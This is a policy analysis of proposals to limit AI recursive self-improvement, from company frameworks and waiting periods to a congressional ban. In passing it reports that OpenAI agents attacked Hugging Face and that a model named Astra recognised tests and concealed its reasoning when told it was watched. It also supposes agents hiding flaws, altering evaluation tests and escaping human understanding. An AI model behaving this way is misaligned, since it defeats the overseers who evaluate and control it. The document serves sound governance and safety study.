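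The multiples in the table are not directly comparable because their baselines differ. If progress in 2024 was faster than the 2018–2024 average, five times the 2024 pace is more than five times Anthropic's baseline. A regulator that wanted one trigger for the whole industry would have to choose a common baseline period, and each company would benefit from one with fast progress because it would raise the threshold.

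OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document for regulators, does not contain the fivefold test. It is the company's framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. It treats self-improvement as a cause of loss of control and sorts models into three tiers, mainly by how well they work alone and how well they can evade monitoring. In the top tier, a model outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects and can work autonomously for long periods. None of the tiers refers to the pace of AI progress, so a fivefold acceleration has no particular consequence under this framework.

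### What "Bare Minimum Mitigations" proposed

Clymer and colleagues looked for thresholds that developers and governments in several countries could share. Their April 2025 paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The group includes researchers at Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China and at Redwood Research in the United States. They describe two thresholds and recommend that developers have certain protections in place by the time AI reaches each one.

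At Threshold One, AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, the paper recommends that developers:

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even if agents do much of this work; and
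- have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

At Threshold Two, agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities. The paper defines this as agents being able to improve themselves or other systems, within about a year, to the point where those systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would do so with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. By then, developers should:

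- quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research; and
- have security strong enough to prevent well-resourced attackers, insiders or the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software.

The duties fit the dangers fairly well. At Threshold One, understanding and monitoring help staff keep control of automated work. At Threshold Two, disclosure gives governments more time to react, and security matters more because a stolen model may keep improving. OpenAI's High threshold also concerns help with research, but its only duty is security.

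Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a legislature could not simply copy them. For Threshold One, they suggest tracking how much code agents write, whether agents can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. For Threshold Two, they add the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much agents help employees, and the speed of improvement on tests of dangerous capabilities. But they propose no specific metric for this threshold, because they think it is hard to forecast whether a trend in self-improvement will continue or level off.

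Parts of the paper are now out of date. The volume of code is no longer a very useful indicator at Anthropic, because Claude already writes most of it and that share can't rise much further. OpenAI may have passed Threshold One, since it reports three agent days for every human day. If those days were equally valuable, agents would be contributing three-quarters of the work. Laying off half the researchers would reduce output by at most half, even if all the agents they supervised stopped as well. Losing the agents would reduce it more, as long as an agent's day was worth more than a third of a researcher's. Agents probably get the easier tasks, so OpenAI's figure isn't conclusive, but the margin is wide.

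The paper also noted that the American and British AI institutes had no mechanism for tracking models in internal use. California's confidential summaries now provide part of such a mechanism, though they go to the state's emergency services office. OpenAI has built something close to the recommended tools for detecting misuse, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Before the attack, it did not monitor every run in which models used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, a substantial amount that a competitor without the same duty could use for research.

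Clymer and colleagues estimated that most of the necessary safety practices would take over two years to prepare. A developer that began when their paper appeared would not be ready until after April 2027.

### Whether the fivefold trigger comes too late

A forum post from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late, leaves certification to the company and uses terms that nobody can measure.

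The objection about lateness depends on the acceleration factor, which is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period. If the factor stays constant, accumulated progress is the factor multiplied by the time that has passed. Seven months at 5x equal 35 months of progress at the earlier rate, or about three years. The post also gives a figure of roughly three years, but it counts "several months" as six, which gives 30 months, or two and a half years. If "several" meant three, the total would be 15 months.

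In OpenAI's example, a generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take four weeks at 5x. Seven or eight generations would therefore fit into the seven months before the lagging indicator confirmed that anything unusual was happening. This leaves out the progress made on the way to 5x. If the pace rose steadily from 1x to 5x over six months, it would average 3x, and those months would add 18 months of progress at the 2024 pace, bringing the total to about four and a half years.

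The post contrasts OpenAI's 5x with Anthropic's 2x, but the practical gap depends on how the pace rises. Suppose both companies used the same baseline and progress suddenly jumped to 5x. The jump would meet Anthropic's test after three months, because nine months at the old pace and three at 5x make 24 months of progress in a year. It could meet OpenAI's lagging indicator at the same time, if "several" months meant three.

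A gradual rise would separate the two tests much more. A company that settled at 4x would meet Anthropic's test after four months, then make four years of progress every year without ever meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator. This is a stronger objection than the three-year figure, because no reading of "several months" would resolve it.

### Who certifies, and against what definition

The post also objects that OpenAI judges its own progress towards the threshold. According to the company's safety report on GPT-5.5, outside organisations, including government institutes in the United States and Britain, helped test the model's biological and cybersecurity capabilities. Self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator, according to the post.

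A dispute over the cybersecurity category shows why this matters. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside experts disagreed over whether OpenAI's model had crossed the Critical threshold, Fortune (2026) reported. One suggested that the threshold might require a more severe class of vulnerability. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. Everyone could at least see that an attack had happened, but outsiders would have much less evidence for judging whether research inside a company had sped up.

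The self-improvement threshold is even looser. The framework doesn't define a "generational" improvement or explain how to judge whether progress is "equivalent" to that of 2024. A company can affect the count of generational improvements by releasing two modest upgrades or waiting to release one large one. The post adds that the framework names no benchmark for a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is the condition for a halt. This gap is awkward because OpenAI is trying to build a similar agent, though not necessarily a superhuman one. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

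The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a comparable system without comparable protections. The post calls this an escape hatch. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. But OpenAI judges the risk itself, and if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would influence the standards of the rest.

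### A two-month time horizon as the substitute

The post proposes a trigger based on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes time horizons for a 50% success rate. The post would require a halt when that horizon passes two months, roughly how long it thinks a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An independent body would decide whether a model had passed that threshold.

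This would improve on OpenAI's threshold by giving a number that outsiders can check and by taking the decision away from the company. It can also take effect earlier, since a test can show what a model is able to do before months of accelerated research have passed.

But the warning time would be shorter than the post's estimate of roughly two years, which assumes that the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months. In May 2026, METR considered its measurements unreliable above a 16-hour horizon. At the post's assumed rate, growing from there to two months of full-time work (about 330 hours) would take about 4.4 doublings, or 15 months. If AI made the horizon grow five times as fast, this would take about three months. Evaluators would also need to build and validate new tasks that take people hundreds of hours before any model reached that horizon.

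The substitute also measures something different, since a time horizon describes how a model performs on test tasks and OpenAI's lagging indicator describes what happens to AI progress. A model could pass a two-month horizon while progress hardly changed, because experiments still had to wait for chips. Conversely, thousands of agents working in parallel on one-week tasks might greatly speed up a company's research without reaching a two-month horizon. The post calls its figure somewhat arbitrary and defends the principle of making a concrete commitment in advance. That principle is sound, but a regulator who adopted this version would be limiting a capability that might not track acceleration.

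### The best defence of OpenAI's design

The three-year figure wrongly assumes that OpenAI would do nothing until the lagging indicator was met. The framework requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical and for those the company forecasts will reach it. It describes High as the earlier milestone by which OpenAI should have made significant progress on its investments in safety and security. A superhuman research agent would also be enough to trigger the halt, with no waiting period. On this reading, the lagging indicator is a backstop in case the tests fail to recognise such an agent.

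It also makes sense to make a backstop hard to trigger. Companies release models irregularly, and one quick generation may reflect a new data centre or research that had been under way for years. Halting development is about the most burdensome duty a policy can impose, so if a single fast release could trigger it, the company would soon face pressure to weaken the rule. Requiring the fast pace to last for months filters out most of these false alarms.

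The post's own evidence partly supports a high multiple. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of how long algorithmic efficiency in pretraining takes to double, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and concludes that even a 5x acceleration might fall within the uncertainty. If someone measured the rate before and after a speed-up, with independent errors of that relative size, a measured 5x would be compatible with a true factor between about 2.2 and 11, which is clearly an acceleration. A measured 2x would be compatible with anything from 0.9 to 4.5, so there might have been no acceleration. A 2x trigger would give earlier warning, but with measurements this poor it would also produce many more false alarms.

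This suggests that the lower multiple could trigger reporting and closer inspection, which do little damage if the alarm is false, and the higher one could trigger a halt. Splitting the duties this way does not help with the problem of developers certifying themselves. Who makes the judgement matters more when a threshold depends heavily on it, and almost every term in OpenAI's threshold does.

### OpenAI's turn towards capability limits

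In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. In November, it proposed a different kind of limit for the whole industry.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the usual focus on how much research AI has automated overlooks how the largest change could come from AI contributions to one part of the process, the search for better pretraining methods. He points to mathematics, where OpenAI's models suddenly began to resolve open problems, and considers a similar run of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027. If he is right, a company could speed up enormously by automating a modest share of its work, provided that share produced the most important ideas.

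Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next. Lower figures mean better predictions. On OpenAI's main test, which uses the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began to produce important mathematical results scored about 0.76. With natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

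Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go beyond a set level until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the condition for passing the first such level focus on how well people can monitor the models.

A perplexity limit would apply regardless of what caused the improvement, which avoids a problem with OpenAI's fivefold test. That test applies only when a model causes the acceleration, so someone has to separate the effect of AI from that of more chips or better human ideas. For example, OpenAI's perplexity figures improved much faster in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest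 models. Under the fivefold test, OpenAI and a regulator could argue for months over how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a commentator at METR who is unsure it is the right metric for pacing development but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the acceleration.

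Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers test on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also misses advances outside pretraining, such as learning to reason step by step, which made models far more capable without improving their perplexity.

Perplexity, like training compute, doesn't measure whether people or AI agents do the research, which is the more serious gap for a rule about recursive self-improvement. A company could comply by keeping its best model just short of the agreed limit, even if its staff had lost track of how agents were building the next one.

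## Allowing AI assistance while limiting autonomy and pace

Another group of proposals addresses how people and AI agents should divide the work that a capability limit still allows. Supporters consider AI help with AI research normal and often useful, so they would not restrict the help itself. They want the law to keep people in charge of how one model leads to the next, and to slow the cycle enough for someone to check each step.

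Two of the fullest statements of this view come from people at leading developers. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, focuses on human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds a limit on speed.

### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026, Ball distinguished weak from strong recursion in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, and strong when the technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. Ball stresses that he speaks only for himself, but his employer would benefit from a law that left weak recursion alone, since the employer's research depends on weak recursion.

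Ball argues that weak recursion is how technologies usually develop. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. As far as he knows, strong recursion has never happened. Even people don't do it, because each generation passes knowledge to its children but does not design better brains for them.

Ball applies the distinction to a study by METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. He suspects that human researchers often specified those tasks, following goals set by managers. If so, the speed-up would be weak recursion. He also points out that developers have greatly increased their inference compute, which powers much of the coding, experiment design and data generation. On his account, a company that gets more research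 by buying more computing is limited by its capital.

Ball thinks weak recursion could raise AI capabilities over the next year or so faster than anything has before, increasing risks in areas such as cryptography and chemical design. He so supports incident disclosure, strong cybersecurity, audits and embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a developer. He also supports laws everywhere to keep AI development under practical human control, but he opposes a ban on using AI to help develop better AI.

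His strongest argument against such a ban is that safety work also relies on weak recursion. Frontier developers use models to watch other agents for misconduct, strengthen internal security, and research alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In the Anthropic experiment, for example, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A blanket ban would stop such work but leave the models already in use as capable as before.

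For the same reason, the exemption for safety work would be hard to police. Ball acknowledges that interpretability and alignment research can also improve capabilities. If a law allowed safety research and restricted everything else, the regulator would have to classify experiments that serve both purposes, and the developer would have a strong incentive to describe them as safety work.

Ball's distinction works well for the extremes. A coding assistant is weak recursion, and a closed loop is strong recursion. But suppose a company's staff set one broad goal each quarter, agents turn it into thousands of experiments, and staff approve the resulting model. People still specify the work, but only very loosely. If they set the goal once a year instead, the agents would have more control, but no single event would mark the change from weak to strong recursion. Ball's question of who specifies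 the work is a good one for an inspector to ask, but the answer will usually be a matter of degree.

### From testing products to slowing research

Amodei moved towards a speed limit over about six months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which need technical testing before they carry passengers. Until then, Anthropic had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws. Amodei now wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's deployment if the risks were unacceptable.

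Amodei's list therefore already included automated research, but as a capability to test models for. He did not propose limiting how a company used its models in research. He thought more aggressive rules might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, but he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

Anthropic published a legislative framework with the June essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Unlike California's revenue test, the spending test would cover a well-funded company with nothing to sell.

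By September, Amodei had decided that testing was not enough, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which worried him because a more capable group with similar aims could have caused catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

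He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps did not include a waiting period or any other numerical limit. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that because laws take time to pass, companies should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime.

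Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that period were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. If slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and they used it to improve alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. This goal is a useful standard for judging the waiting period he proposed two months later.

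### The five principles of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. His five principles, in order, are:

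1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that presented an unacceptable risk to the public, but it would have to follow a defined procedure.
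3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors with roughly the access of an employee would check whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
4. **A speed limit to prevent full RSI.** A company that had trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.
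5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The capability thresholds are the least developed of these ideas. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers them to caps on computing and wants a qualified agency to set them, but does not propose specific thresholds himself.

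His June position would have let the government block a model's deployment, and the outline extends that power to training and internal use. The company in the earlier example, which runs thousands of research agents on a model it never sells, would have to assess the risks before starting and then wait before putting the agents to work on a successor.

Ball distinguishes two kinds of recursion, whereas Amodei treats RSI as a spectrum (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The spectrum runs from mundane tasks, such as writing code to filter data, to models building their successors "without any human intervention and understanding", which Amodei calls full RSI. He thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. He proposes the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between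 the two ends.

A waiting period is easier to enforce than a limit on autonomy, because an inspector can compare the date training finished with the date the model began research work. But the law would have to define when training finishes. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the final version. If the rule covered only the finished model, a company could use a late copy to work on the successor during the finished model's 60-day wait.

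Anthropic is testing a shorter wait of 14 days for models that advance the state of the art, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During the wait, Anthropic can still use a model for security and safety research once it has confirmed the model is safe to use internally. The company has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the 14-day wait over time. Amodei describes these measures as experiments.

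### How much a waiting period would slow progress

If each new model must wait 60 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most about six generations in a year (365 / 60). A 90-day wait allows about four, and Anthropic's 14-day version allows 26. The real numbers would be lower because building a successor also takes time. If that took 60 days after a 60-day wait, there would be about three generations a year.

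The rule does not limit how much each generation improves. If each one makes research 1.5 times as productive, six generations would multiply productivity by about 11, and four would multiply it by about 5. But if the company raised the gain per generation to about 1.84, four generations would also multiply productivity by about 11. A waiting period gives it some reason to try, since larger jumps would mean fewer waits. Larger jumps would also give evaluators more unfamiliar behaviour to study at once.

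A company could also overlap the waiting periods. If it finished a model every month and held each for 60 days, it would still get a new research model every month after the first wait. Its agents would be two months behind its best model, but they would keep improving.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposed waiting period in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. Roughly speaking, these estimated delays are short because research continues during each wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

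Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, gives similar figures for earlier milestones:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research continues in the meantime.

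All of these delays are much shorter than Amodei's "extra year or two". Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland describes his as highly uncertain. They may also overstate the delay the proposal would cause. Lifland assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under Amodei's version, a company could make ten small upgrades, none of them significant alone, and never have to wait. A law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so that small gains would add up.

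Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waits "too fast", Common Dreams reported. He said that Amodei's policies would let the industry get dangerously close to full RSI, and that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The modelling largely supports him on acceleration. Lifland still finds the idea promising, but would make the period longer, and he values Anthropic's trial as practice.

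Amodei's outline already allows an agency to extend the wait. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, Gould and Bostock's result implies that a wait of about 174 days would postpone superintelligence by a year. The wait would probably have to be longer, since each day of waiting added about 2.6 days of delay in their 14-day case but only 2.1 in their 60-day case. An agency that wanted to achieve Amodei's goal might therefore have to start with a wait of six months or more.

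International competition limits how much an agency could slow AI development. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres. These controls could preserve some of the lead, but they would not make Chinese developers wait.

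A waiting period could still be worthwhile even if it delayed progress very little. It would give human researchers time to study a new model before that model influences its successor, for example by writing training data. If the model had learned to hide mistakes or favour its own designs, the researchers would have a chance to notice. Yoon's objection does not affect this benefit, but the benefit depends on whether people can find such flaws.

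### Whether anyone can judge each model

A waiting period ends on a set date, but most of the other powers Amodei proposes require someone to judge whether a particular model is safe enough. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal also requires this judgment, because it calls for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Nuclear plant operators have long had to produce them. The developer has to show that continuing is safe, and can't meet the requirement just by waiting.

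Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that case-by-case approval can work. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose. Companies might then carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

OpenAI's experience with Astra gives this objection some support. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the researchers who tested the model found it could recognise a test about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

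A strict safety-case rule would have treated the testers' uncertainty as a reason to stop, so the episode also supports putting the burden of proof on the developer. But it does not show that anyone could have produced a convincing case. If nobody can, the rule amounts to a halt, and regulators would face heavy pressure to accept weaker arguments and would probably end up giving the stamp of approval that Westover and Sheffield describe.

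Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies can use for AI research. Such a cap would not require anyone to judge a model's safety, and it could cover the inference compute of research agents. Like a training threshold, it would become less effective as agents found more efficient methods. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models. He accepts that its decisions would be contested and flawed, but he prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

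Company risk assessments have a similar problem. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports requiring them but cannot see how to specify a report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. He also reports that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

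### The October draft bill

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them. He points to a federal bill that the industry drafted in October 2026. According to Common Dreams' summary of his account, the draft would override certain state AI laws and prevent the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock says it is the only federal bill that Anthropic has supported.

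Amodei's essay conflicts with the draft on both points. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would let the government act against an "unacceptable" risk. The second difference matters especially for automated research. Agents might take over a company's research gradually, with staff understanding less each month. A regulator could reasonably find that risk unacceptable long before it could prove a catastrophe was imminent.

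Anthropic's record in the states is better. In his June essay, Amodei says the company helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. But these are mainly transparency laws, so Anthropic's support for them is weak evidence that it would accept a government power to stop its training runs.

Bullock believes Anthropic's explanation is that it supported the October draft by mistake, which he does not find plausible. Amodei has since promised to make passing as much of his outline as possible one of his top priorities. To test this promise, Bullock proposes that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

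Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already raised a broader conflict of interest after the September essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the proposal came from a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

Amodei's call for binding law partly answers Karpf. A waiting period would also be an odd way for a leading company to protect its position, since it would most delay the company with the newest model. If a law followed Anthropic's trial and covered only models that advanced the state of the art, a competitor still catching up would not have to wait. Anthropic would still have an interest in the details, such as what counts as a significant improvement and which research is exempt as safety work.

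### Approval without understanding

Ball wants people to control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". This is the hardest part of the approach to write into law, because a signature doesn't show that the signer understood the work or could realistically have refused.

Amodei's definition of full RSI has the same difficulty. A ban on research that lacked both human intervention and human understanding would still permit research that people approved without understanding it, so the law would need to require both. Summaries of the definition can leave out understanding, as Diario TI's does when it describes full RSI simply as an AI building its successor without human participation.

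Even conscientious reviewers may not have enough time. Suppose agents propose 10,000 changes to the training method for the next model, and 20 experts review them during a 60-day wait. With about 40 working days of eight hours each, the experts have 6,400 hours in total, or about 38 minutes per change. That might be enough for many small changes. If the next generation of agents proposes 50,000 changes, the same experts would have less than eight minutes for each, even if the company observes the full wait and gets every required signature.

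The reviewers could use AI to summarise the changes and pick out the important ones. This is weak recursion again, and Ball would regard it as a normal part of safety work. But the reviewers would then rely on a model to identify which changes need their attention. They could use a different model from the one that proposed the changes and check a sample themselves. That would catch many ordinary errors, though two models trained on similar data might miss the same flaw.

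Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants people to retain control, also relies on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak's approach would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Amodei's waiting period is at least a concrete attempt to limit the pace, but its length is set in calendar time rather than by how much there is to understand.

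A law could instead end the wait only when named staff can explain the main changes, the evidence for them and the reasons for rejecting alternatives. Independent assessors could test this with comprehension audits, in which they question staff about work those staff have approved. The law could also forbid agents to change the tests used to decide whether a new model is better, and require the company to give reviewers the authority to stop a project without harming their own careers.

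These duties would slow research most at the companies that had automated it furthest, because their staff would have the most to learn before they could approve a successor. The duties would also be expensive, and companies would dispute how much detail a person needs to know. No single engineer understands every part of a modern airliner, and a regulator could not reasonably demand that one person understand every part of a frontier model. It could instead require the company to be able to identify, for each important decision, someone who understands that decision.

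## Banning self-improving systems before they are built

A legislature that doubts whether staff can understand the models they approve could forbid AI systems to build their own successors. Supporters want this ban in place before any company has such a system. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development. That same month, Representative Ro Khanna announced a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement itself.

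### Why the line would come so early

The case for prohibition begins with the claim that acting too late is worse than acting too early. A government that bans a technology too early loses some time and some benefits, but it can lift the ban. If it waits too long, it may be unable to correct the mistake, because people may no longer understand the systems well enough to judge them or be able to shut them down.

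Some researchers hope to avoid this by having AI take over alignment research. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer objects in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that if people hand over all of it, building the automated researcher will be their last alignment work. Any mistake they make then could carry through to every later system. He doubts that they can do this work well without knowing what kind of outcome they are preparing for.

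Conitzer describes three possible outcomes if recursive self-improvement takes off. AI might become a far stronger version of today's systems, still mostly confined to computers. It might act directly in the physical world, running factories and robots, while reasoning in ways that people can follow. Or it might understand the world so differently that people could no longer give it useful feedback. Better cybersecurity would help with the first outcome but do little about the third. Conitzer isn't sure that anyone has given much thought to which is most likely.

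In October 2026, a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. A regulator would struggle to turn that spreadsheet into an approval test, which is a fair argument for making prohibition the default.

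It may also be hard to see when development has crossed the line into recursive self-improvement. Conitzer imagines AI doing all the work while people supply hardware and approve each step. They might gradually lose track of what was happening but let it continue because the AI argued that it was safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after software has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to such simple software on familiar questions, engineers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman system.

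The line must be set earlier the longer a regulator takes to detect and stop a crossing. If that takes six months and AI progress becomes five times faster, the field would make 30 months of progress at the ordinary pace during that time. A line that seems too cautious today could therefore be barely early enough.

Supporters of a ban also distrust voluntary restraint. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Sanders' office noted in early September that major AI companies had promised to halt or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. That argument was somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training that summer. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and Anthropic had already weakened its pledge to pause.

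The main weakness in the case for a ban is that nobody knows whether the danger is real. Conitzer accepts that the process might stall and leave somewhat better AI of the same kind. A ban would then have delayed useful products and safety research for nothing. According to Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, which Conitzer quotes, slow processes such as long-term drug studies would still set the pace of change for most people. That makes sudden disaster seem less likely, but it also means a ban would sacrifice less, since many of the benefits would have arrived slowly anyway.

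### What the Sanders-Casar bill would prohibit

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Both bills are still in committee. They would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development and then require federal permission to resume it.

The pause depends on training compute. The Standard reports that the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. The EU imposes much lighter duties at the same threshold. Under the bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

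Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, so products already on the market could apparently stay there. But the ban on fine-tuning might prevent useful fixes. If a company discovered that a released model was helping people write malicious software, it could not retrain the model to stop this during the pause without an exemption. It might have to withdraw the model or rely on filters around it.

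The compute trigger also leaves room for automated research, so the pause would delay the next large model without necessarily delaying the research that goes into it. Throughout the pause, a company could run a released model as thousands of agents looking for better training methods, keeping each experiment at 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. The company could then use any methods they found in its first large run afterwards.

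Whether the bill closes this gap depends on how it treats precursors. According to The Standard, it would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Casar said in the sponsors' announcement that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). He also told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

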